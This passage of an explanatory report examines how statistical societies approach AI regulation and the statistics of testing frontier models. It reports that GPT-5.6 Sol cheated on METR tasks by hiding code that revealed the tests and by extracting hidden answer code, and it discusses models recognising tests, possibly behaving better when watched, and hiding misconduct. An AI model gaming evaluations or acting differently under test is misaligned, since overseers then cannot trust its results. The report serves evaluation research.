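The society's first recommendation, that either AISI or the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology should look for the gaps, soon ran into difficulty. Later in July a new prime minister abolished the department and split its work three ways, with AI going to the Cabinet Office and a new office for the prime minister, according to the Institute for Government. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement, MPs were still asking where the department's teams would go. The society's letter to the minister did not mention the old department and asked for "clear ownership" of issues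 that cut across sectors.

Under the second recommendation, the society also wants a new "colour book" on AI. The colour books are the British government's manuals on subjects such as appraising and evaluating public spending. In September the government published a toolkit to help public bodies manage the risks of AI projects. According to the law firm TLT (2026), it covers nine categories of risk, including fairness and technical robustness. The toolkit partly meets the request, but the society wants a manual that statisticians help write and that changes with the technology.

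The fifth recommendation reflects the society's view that buyers of AI often don't know what to ask. In January 2026 the government was considering an AI Growth Lab, a scheme to relax certain rules for companies trying out AI under supervision. The society replied in *RSS Submission to AI Growth Lab Call for Evidence* (2026) that this would help somewhat but would not address the biggest barriers to using AI, including a lack of skills.

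### The power to require evidence

The third recommendation would affect AI companies most. The society wants regulators to be able to make firms produce new evidence, not just hand over documents they already have.

The benefits chatbot's logs record what it told its users, but not what it would have told them if they had written differently. Users with poor English may also have more complicated cases, so a regulator who finds worse answers in their conversations can't be sure of the cause. To find out, someone has to ask the chatbot the same question many times, changing only the quality of the English. Under the society's proposal, a regulator could order the company to run this test.

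The society adds that firms often have little incentive to look for harm. If regulators can see only existing records, a company that tests its chatbot for unfairness and finds some is worse off than a rival that never checks. Medicines regulators avoid this problem by requiring companies to run trials before selling a drug.

The idea may owe something to competition law. In early 2026 the government consulted on changes to its competition regime, including stronger powers to investigate algorithms, as shown in *Comments to the UK Department for Business and Trade for Its Consultation* (2026) by ITIF, an American think tank. The society announced its own response under the headline *Algorithms need accountability*. Its July paper lists "anti-competitive" outcomes among the harms that regulators may miss, although none of the paper's three case studies is about competition. The society had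 also suggested a voluntary version of the idea in *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, which proposed that companies should have to commit to robust evaluation before they could take part in the lab.

The July paper doesn't define "high-risk", say who would design the tests, or set out what would happen to a firm that refused. It is also unclear whether the duty would fall on the company that sells a product or the company that built the underlying model. A small firm that sells a chatbot based on a frontier model can test its own product, but it can't inspect the model's training data or stop the developer from changing the model.

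Companies would also be producing evidence about themselves, which the New Jersey court objected to in the TrueAllele case. A regulator could reduce this problem by designing the test and choosing the questions itself, but it would need statisticians to do that. The power to require evidence therefore depends heavily on the recommendation to build statistical capability.

Some regulators doubt that new powers are their main need. In February 2026 several told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing law was largely adequate to deal with discrimination by AI, but that they were short of money and staff. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35% cut. The Information Commissioner's Office told the same inquiry that the privacy problems AI raises were not "insurmountable under the current legislation",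 according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

This testimony supports the society's request for staff more than its request for powers. But the regulators mainly discussed whether the law lets them act against discrimination, while the society worries that nobody may discover it. The society's letter to the minister also described the power more loosely than it had in July. It asked that regulators be able to "require and scrutinise" evidence, without saying that firms should have to generate it. A minister could meet that request by letting regulators demand existing documents, which would defeat most of its purpose.

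### The AI tutor

AI tutors are programs that teach pupils through conversation and adapt to their answers. The government supports the use of AI tutors in English schools, and the society thinks the lack of regulation is especially serious here.

An AI tutor has to work out what a pupil knows from a small number of typed answers. Suppose a girl solves 3x + 5 = 20 in her head and types only "5". The society says current tutors may mark an answer incorrect because the pupil skipped a step. If hers does, it may infer that she cannot solve equations and give her easier ones. She gets bored and makes careless mistakes, which seem to confirm that she is struggling. Because the tutor no longer gives her hard equations, she has no chance to show that it was wrong. The tutor could also make the opposite mistake with a boy who guesses two answers correctly, and give him work he can't follow.

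In both cases, the society expects errors to compound because the AI tutor's first estimate determines which questions it asks, and so what it can learn about the pupil afterwards. A wrong explanation or a badly chosen order of topics can have the same effect, and the pupil may end up with misunderstandings or lose interest. Human teachers misjudge pupils too, but a fault in an AI tutor may affect every pupil who works in a particular way, in every school that uses it. For example, if children who learned arithmetic abroad tend to set out their work differently, the tutor may underestimate most of them. Neither the children nor their teachers would know, because as far as the society is aware, current tutors do not usually show how confident they are in their judgements.

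No English regulator clearly has the job of checking whether AI used in teaching is reliable. Ofsted inspects the quality of education in schools, and Ofqual regulates exams and qualifications, but neither has an explicit mandate to do this. Schools and individual teachers have to judge a product themselves, with little information about how it was tested. The same is true of the tools that teachers use to plan lessons and mark work. The society also thinks that software for detecting whether pupils have used AI needs oversight, as does the EU, which classes such software as high-risk.

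The society wants a regulator to require evidence before schools adopt an AI tutor and for as long as they use it. The evidence should show how reliable the tutor's guidance is, how well it suits the individual pupil, whether it is biased, and in which settings the tutor is safe to use. Teachers should receive a clear account of the tutor's limits. The society does not specify the tests, and it wants the government to pay statisticians to develop them with teachers, pupils and education researchers. One simple test would be to give pupils an ordinary written exam after a few weeks and compare the results with the tutor's estimates, separately for different groups of children. The company would need to repeat the test after each major update to the underlying model.

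Others have found such tests hard to design. A panel that advises the government on responsible AI has begun working with programmes exploring AI tutors. Its chair, Tennison (2026), reports in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that language models' outputs are hard to evaluate, especially when a public body has no set of questions with good answers to compare them with.

The society has not shown that AI tutors harm pupils. It bases its description of their faults on its "understanding" of current products and cites no trial, though it also says that evidence on how they perform for different groups of pupils is limited. It also doesn't consider what pupils would lose from a delay. A child whose parents can't afford a private tutor may learn more with a flawed AI tutor than with no tutor. A regulator should compare the AI tutor with the help the child would otherwise get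 rather than with a perfect teacher.

### Health and finance

In health research, the society worries about privacy and the reliability of results. Researchers usually anonymise patient records by removing names and other identifying details, but an AI system may be able to pick out one person from a rare combination of illness, age and genes. Whether a dataset is anonymous therefore depends on which models are available and what other data someone could link to it. The society wants those responsible for health data to test it against realistic attempts to identify people, and to repeat the tests as models improve. It also points out that scientists may not be able to reproduce a finding that relied on AI, because they lack the same model or computing power, or because the model gives different answers each time. It proposes that researchers measure and report how stable their results are.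 The ICO, the Health Research Authority, the medicines regulator and NHS bodies each cover part of this field, but none is responsible for assessing how reliably AI performs in research.

The finance case concerns "targeted support", a new service in which a firm makes recommendations to groups of similar customers without giving each one personal advice. How good a recommendation is depends on how similar the customers are. A suggestion that suits most people in their fifties with a small pension may be wrong for someone who also has large debts, and the system may not show how it formed the group or how much its members differ. A small change in what a customer types may also change the advice without her knowing. The FCA regulates the advice firms give more than the software behind it, and the society thinks that having it approve every AI system would be neither feasible nor desirable.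 The society asks the FCA to tell firms what to expect from AI tools and to emphasise openness about how they group customers. It asks for much less here than it does for AI tutors, probably because financial firms already answer to a regulator for their advice.

### What the society does not ask for

The society doesn't propose licensing the companies that build frontier models or limiting what they may train. It mentions existential risk in the July paper only to explain that AISI focuses on it and that someone else may therefore need to look for gaps in ordinary regulation. That description of AISI is too narrow, since the 2025 joint testing exercise that the institute helped to lead also covered fraud and phishing.

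The society used to pay more attention to frontier systems. Its 2024 briefing listed "apocalyptic scenarios" among the risks that evaluation should guard against, and in January 2025 the society asked how AISI would measure the abilities of frontier models. Its 2026 papers hardly mention these concerns.

The power to require evidence could still affect a frontier developer if a hospital or bank used its model for something high-risk. It would probably not cover a model the developer kept for its own use, or a danger that isn't specific to one sector, such as cyberattacks. In September the FCA published a review of how financial firms are preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities, according to TLT, but its guidance was for firms that might be attacked, not for the models' developers.

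A good argument for this restraint is that statisticians have no special knowledge of how likely AI is to escape human control, and the society's advice is easier to trust because it has mostly kept to subjects its members know. But a minister who followed all five recommendations would still need advice from elsewhere on the risks that most worry the mathematicians in the Royal Society.

### Objections and replies

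*AI is Statistics* cites a very weak source for its claim that OpenAI's research has shown that forcing models to explain their thinking in English leads to deception, because they learn to give explanations that satisfy people. The footnote cites a post titled "GPT-6: The AI That Thinks in Its Own Secret Language" on Medium, a website where anyone can publish. The society tells others to check their evidence, so it should have cited the research itself. The paper also welcomes early access to models for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a forerunner of AISI that had changed its name by the end of 2023. None of the July recommendations depends on either passage. The claim about deception supports only a request for more research into how models work, which is reasonable even if the claim is wrong.

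A more familiar objection is that the recommendations would create jobs for statisticians. The 2025 position paper is the most open to this charge, because in it the society asked for more recognition of chartered professionals and saw a role for itself in accrediting university degrees in AI. The July paper contains neither proposal. People with less to gain have identified the same problem. Tennison's panel found that public bodies struggle to test language models, and the regulators who appeared before Parliament said they lacked the resources to do more, although they had an interest in larger budgets. This is good evidence that regulators need more people who can evaluate AI, but weaker evidence that those people should be statisticians rather than, for example, software engineers or teachers. The society partly concedes this when it says that teachers and education researchers should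 help design tests for AI tutors.

The most important objection is to the idea that AI is statistics, because how a system works does not settle what it can do. In the March paper the society calls AI tools "statistical engines" that work in a way "fundamentally different to how humans think", and says that many AI systems cannot reason about cause and effect. But a chess program only does arithmetic, and it can beat any human player. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society know that language models produce text by predicting words, and the best ones still impressed them. A regulator who took "statistical engine" to mean "incapable of real reasoning" might not check for dangerous abilities.

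The society's best reply is that its recommendations do not depend on the slogan. Examiners test medical students on a range of cases because one correct diagnosis proves little, not because they think students cannot reason. An AI system that reasoned better than any doctor would still make some mistakes, and might make more with some patients than with others. A regulator would need a good sample of its decisions to find out how often it makes mistakes and with which patients.

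## Statistical problems in testing frontier models

The Royal Statistical Society's point about needing a good sample also applies to frontier models. Testers often run a test only a few times or on a small number of tasks, and readers tend to remember a single figure. A statistician can work out how strong a conclusion that figure supports.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

In spring 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, on The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack in which the model has to take over a company's computer network in 32 steps. AISI thinks this would take a human about 20 hours. No earlier model had finished. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved at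 a later stage, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

The apparent doubling of the success rate could be due to chance. A model chooses its words partly at random, so another ten attempts would probably give a different count. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

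The textbook interval takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small samples. If a model fails all ten attempts, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the testers had proved the task impossible. In 1927 the American statistician Edwin Wilson published a better method. He asked which true success rates are compatible with the result, and kept every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, calculating the standard error from the supposed true rate and not from the sample. This leads to a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

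(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the older checkpoint, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The first two terms add to 0.492, the square-root term is 0.343, and the divisor is 1.384, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The same calculation for the newer checkpoint gives 31% to 83%.

The two intervals overlap a good deal, but overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the checkpoints directly. Of the 20 attempts, nine finished and eleven failed. If these results were split at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. A gap as large as the one AISI saw would therefore be quite common even if the checkpoints were equally good. An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs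 from the newer checkpoint doing 12 percentage points worse to it doing 60 points better.

These 20 attempts are too few on their own to establish an improvement. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would be expensive because the model may process up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) in each attempt.

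The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the headline figures alone are too little evidence of that. AISI also found that it finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Comparing the average number of steps completed would also help, because in a count of completed attacks, a run that stops at step 31 scores the same as one that stops at step 2.

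For some purposes the difference hardly matters. One success shows that a model can complete the attack, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, it is nearly 70%. A government deciding whether to warn businesses about models like this one could have acted on the first result.

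### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often aim to show that something almost never happens. If a developer asks its model 300 times for help with a dangerous task and the model refuses every time, the true failure rate may still be above zero.

Call the true rate p. The chance that a single trial passes without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

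(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than about 1% of the time. If the model received a million such requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. After 30,000 clean trials, the bound falls to 0.01%, which still allows 100 failures a day. To show that failures were rarer than one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean trials, and a single failure in that many trials would raise the bound to nearly five in three million.

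The same problem limits tests of reliability. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, publishes estimates of how difficult a task a model can complete 50% or 80% of the time, but it publishes no estimate for 99%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a 99% estimate would need many more tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones. If a fault makes one task in a hundred impossible to solve, even a perfect model would score only 99%.

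### Why 60 runs may be worth 14

Both calculations above assume that trials are independent, but often they aren't. A tester can turn 30 dangerous requests into 300 by rewording each one ten times, but if the model always treats the ten versions alike, she has effectively run only 30 trials. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 10% instead of 1%. Translations of one question, or several questions about one document, raise the same problem to a lesser degree.

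METR's data show how strong the dependence can be. METR runs each task six times. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The result therefore depended largely on the task, and a third run of a task the model had already solved twice added little information.

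A standard formula puts a number on this. If testers run each task m times, N runs in total are worth about

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Then ρ is two-thirds, and six runs on each of ten tasks are worth only about 14 independent runs, not 60. Running the ten tasks forever would never be worth more than 15. The only way to learn much more is to write new tasks, which costs far more than pressing a button again.

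To calculate how uncertain its results are on a set of short cyber tasks, AISI draws a new random sample from those tasks, then a sample of runs within each task. It repeats this 1,000 times and measures how much the estimate varies. Resampling only the runs would make the interval too narrow, because it would leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

The same caution applies to the ten attempts at The Last Ones, which were all made on one network. The interval of 11% to 60% therefore estimates how often the older checkpoint would take over that network, not how its success would vary across others. AISI has only two such simulations and does not use them to estimate trends.

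Dependence can also help testers. When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard task lowers both scores, so comparing the models task by task removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty. Scores are harder to compare when the models were given different tests.

### Measuring ability in hours

A percentage score depends on how hard the test is, so a score of 70% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed a different unit, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

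METR first pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and relies on estimates. It then gives each task to the model and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b log t)))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are the values that best fit the model's results. The probability is one half where log t equals a/b, and that value of t is the horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models usually finish much faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR compares the model to a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

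The curve's position is easiest to determine when a model solves the easier tasks and fails the harder ones. The journalist Timothy Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that when a model also solves many of the hardest tasks, the data no longer show where its abilities end. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. For an early version of Mythos Preview, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

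METR has tried to keep up by adding tasks. A revision in January increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But only five take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out that more of these tasks have guessed times, because it is hard to pay several experts to spend days on one problem.

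AISI ran into the same limit with its short cyber tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Six solved tasks are very weak evidence of reliability. By the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates, a model that would fail 39% of similar tasks still has a 5% chance of solving all six. AISI also caps each run at 2.5 million tokens. It says the cap understates what the models can do, but without the cap they succeed so often that nobody could calculate a horizon.

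Trend estimates are somewhat more robust than individual measurements. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When any one model was left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But AISI's estimate had been eight months as recently as November 2025, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above the newer trend. AISI could not say whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

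The time horizon is also a somewhat doubtful unit for measuring progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together, and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve instead of assuming a straight line. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with time. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Reading the chart as a record of steady progress may overstate how much models improved in the years when their horizons rose from two minutes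 to 30.

### How the score depends on what counts as cheating

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions, and this code revealed the tests its final answer had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

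METR (2026) published the results under three ways of scoring these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

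More runs would not solve this problem, because each of the three rules suits a different question. Someone who wants to use the model for honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what it could achieve by any means might count at least some cheating as success, although finding the answer to a test is not the same as being able to do the task. Leaving out the runs with cheating may bias the result, because the model probably cheated more on some kinds of task than on others. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, too.

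METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed very little to it. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" could not have known this, so METR was right to publish all three.

### Faulty questions

Tests can also mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real software projects, and developers used it for years to advertise their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding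 ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

The 59.4% fault rate applies to the problems OpenAI audited and can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the full set, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 problems are faulty. Even 16% is enough to matter when competing models differ by two or three percentage points. A very high score may even be a bad sign, because if a test rejects correct solutions, a model that passes it may have memorised the expected one.

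In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The new version dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest level went from 50 problems to 43. Few people can solve these problems, so few can notice when an official answer is wrong. Checking becomes more difficult as models improve and testers need harder questions.

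A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but is calculated on the assumption that the marking is correct, so it doesn't reflect any of these faults. If bad tests reject 16% of a model's correct answers, running the model a thousand times only narrows the interval around a wrong score.

### Whether a test measures what people think it does

A test can have good questions and accurate marking and still not measure what people think it measures. Psychologists say such a test lacks construct validity. For example, an arithmetic test full of long word problems may measure reading ability instead.

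For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many benchmarks claimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning or safety, without defining it clearly, and only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Readers of most of these papers therefore could not tell whether one model was better than another or had scored higher by chance.

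METR's time horizon has a clearer definition than most measures, but people dispute what it shows. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. He writes that the tasks are artificial and that the people timed on them were a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the point about artificial tasks. A computer can mark all of them, few penalize mistakes severely, and none requires working with other people or AI agents. When METR had people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks, the models did substantially worse.

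The human sample is also a weakness, although it is less clear which way it biases the results. METR thinks its times are too long, because its contractors know less about each project than the people who would normally do the work. But it averages only successful attempts, which probably makes the times for hard tasks too short, since the people who gave up might have needed longest. If these errors affect short and long tasks in the same way, they change the horizon more than its growth rate.

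Witkin goes too far in saying that we learn almost nothing from the measure. A model that can finish a software task that takes an expert ten hours is more useful, and potentially more dangerous, than one limited to ten-minute tasks. Fithian more moderately suggests publishing each horizon with diagnostic plots showing how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for the AI.

In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its researchers wrote in the title of their post that AI capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time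 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to much of what researchers do, but they again require human markers, who disagree with one another and get tired.

### From the test to the world

A simulated attack can differ greatly from a real one, which is another form of distribution shift. AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them and fewer security tools than many real companies have, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore did not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. But its results may also understate the danger, since the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a determined attacker could pay for more.

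Events after a model's release provide some evidence, but they are hard to interpret. In a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, Epoch AI reported that sceptics had pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe could mean that the tests exaggerate the danger, that the developer's safeguards worked, or that attackers need time to learn how to use a new tool.

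OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 AI agents working on the company's own research succeeded in 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. On METR's tests, by contrast, Opus 4.6 already succeeded in about 50% of 12-hour tasks in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such comparisons that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work.

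The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's figures rely on estimates of how long the tasks would take and whether the agents succeeded. They also cover different models and a different kind of work from METR's. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

The figures also show how much the average success rate depends on the mix of tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose one team gives them four monitoring tasks for every coding task, and another team does the reverse. The first team would see a success rate of about 68% and the second about 36%, using the same system. A tester who publishes one average in effect assumes that everyone's work has the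 same mix of tasks as the test.

The problem is worse for safety because some users look for failures. The rule of three bounds the failure rate for requests that resemble the trials, so it is of very little use in estimating the risk from a person who rewrites a forbidden request until the model complies.

### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to its safety report as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

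All the calculations above assume that a model's behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour in use, which may not hold if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. If a developer runs 30,000 trials without a failure, only 3,000 of them are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate in use is about one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no bound. In practice nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises. Counting the cases in which it mentions the test gives only a minimum, because it may recognise a test without showing it.

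A model's recognition that it is being tested does not prove bad intentions. The model might behave exactly as it would have anyway, and people also take more care in an exam than at work. But testers can no longer assume that a larger sample brings them closer to the truth, because more trials reduce random error but not the bias that arises if the model behaves differently in tests than in use.

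It also makes good results ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would have noticed something worse. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This caution is sensible, but taken too far it would make the hypothesis of hidden misconduct impossible to refute, because both good and bad behaviour would support it. To tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misconduct, testers need evidence from outside the test, such as the developer's records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

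### What statistics cannot settle

METR focused mainly on what GPT-5.6 Sol was able to do, and less on whether it was inclined to do harm, because it considers ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. Others might have used the same weeks to test whether the model gives worse medical advice to poor people. Statistical methods cannot determine which choice is right, because deciding which harms matter most requires a view about what is worth protecting. Statisticians can, however, warn that testers tend to favour harms that a computer can score automatically.

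The usual standards of evidence also involve a choice of this kind. By those standards, AISI's 20 attempts do not show that the newer checkpoint is better at taking over networks, but they are also compatible with its being far better. People who agree about the data may still stress different findings, depending on who they think should bear the consequences of a mistake. Those who think a developer should be free to release a model unless others prove it dangerous will stress the first finding, while those who think the developer should have to prove it safe will stress the second.

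The same is true of how much risk to accept. One failure in 10,000 may be tolerable if the failure is a bad recipe, but not if it is usable help with a biological weapon. A model that refuses more dangerous requests will usually also refuse more legitimate ones, such as those from people hired to find weaknesses in a hospital's computers before criminals do. Good tests can estimate how often a model helps with dangerous requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones, but a developer that sets its own limit is deciding how much danger other people must live with.

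## The American Statistical Association: voluntary guidelines and professional ethics

The American Statistical Association wants AI companies to follow good statistical practice, but in its main documents on AI it does not ask the government to compel them. It has mostly left that decision to developers and the statisticians who work for them. Nearly all of its advice concerns AI in general, not frontier models.

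### Two statements for the profession

The association's board issued *The Role of Statistics in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* on 4 August 2023. The board argued that all data contain some randomness, and that statisticians know how to tell a real pattern from chance and a cause from a correlation. For example, if patients flagged by a hospital's AI tool died more often, a statistician would ask whether the tool detected existing illness or led doctors to treat those patients differently. The board asked nothing of governments or AI companies, but it admitted that statisticians had things to learn too, such as how to run large computing projects, if they wanted to stay relevant.

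On 8 October 2024 the American Statistical Association followed this with a statement of ethical principles for people who use statistics in their work: accountability, transparency and fairness. Practitioners and their organisations should be able to audit and justify the AI systems they use or help to build. This means setting limits on what a system may do, checking its quality at planned points, monitoring it over time and deciding in advance how to respond to a failed check. Practitioners should also try to disclose known biases in the data and look for ways a system treats some groups unfairly.

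A statistician at a frontier developer could do much of this, but she would be examining her own employer's system, which is a much weaker check than an outside audit. She also usually couldn't publish her findings without permission. The statement only "encourages" practitioners to share how well they have validated a system, and doesn't explain what to do if an employer objects.

Tractenberg (2024), in *Ethical Statistical Practice and Ethical AI*, thought the statement was too short. She compared it with eight principles that an earlier review had found in 36 documents on ethical AI, and pointed out that its three headings leave out five of them, including privacy and human control. Her more serious complaint was that the statement did little more than link to the association's existing Ethical Guidelines, whose 72 elements apply to anyone who practises statistics. She argued that this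 limited its authority to present its advice as an obligation.

She is right that a detailed code is harder to evade than three general principles. But the published statement mentions both privacy and human oversight and says the Ethical Guidelines apply to the use of AI. Her comparison is dated two months before the statement came out, so she may have been working from a draft.

### Advice to the government in 2025

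In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on an AI Action Plan, which would carry out an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The association replied on 14 March with *ASA Response to the OSTP Request for Information* (2025), which made five recommendations. The association wrote that these followed the order's aims, including not overburdening private enterprise.

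Under voluntary guidelines, developers would follow agreed methods for testing their models and stating how uncertain the results are. One of the association's examples is cross-validation, in which a developer divides its data into, say, ten parts, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. A model that has only memorised its training data will do badly on the part it has not seen. Cross-validation works well for a small program that predicts which patients will return to hospital, but it is impractical for a frontier model because training one ten times would cost too much.

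**Standard benchmarks.** Developers of similar products would report the same measures of accuracy, fairness and uncertainty, so that buyers could compare them. Fairness is the hardest to standardise. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 20% of another, and an AI tool catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both. The tool is fair if judged by its error rates, which are the same for both groups. By another common measure it is unfair, because a flagged patient has a 50% chance of being ill in the first group and a 69% chance in the second. Somebody has to choose between these measures before anyone can set a fairness benchmark.

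The government would give developers incentives to record and share how they checked their data, validated their models and protected people's privacy. The association doesn't say what the incentives would be, but government departments could, for example, prefer suppliers that provide these records. The association had already commented on government purchases of AI in April 2024, when it pointed officials to existing ethical frameworks.

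Statisticians would work with developers and officials on better ways to evaluate AI. The association wanted the government to keep supporting joint work between two programmes, one that gives researchers resources for AI and one that helps them use restricted government data. The programmes were already trying to make a version of some restricted data that would be safe to use in AI research.

**Statistical literacy.** Courses for AI developers would include more statistics, so that they could recognise problems such as overfitting and biased data.

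The association went a little further on 29 May in *ASA Response to NSF Request for Information* (2025), about the national plan for AI research. It said systematic validation was "urgently needed", and recommended national guidelines on documenting AI systems and "regulatory-grade evaluation frameworks" for uses such as public services. "Regulatory-grade" suggests evidence good enough for a regulator to rely on, but the association did not propose that any regulator require such evidence.

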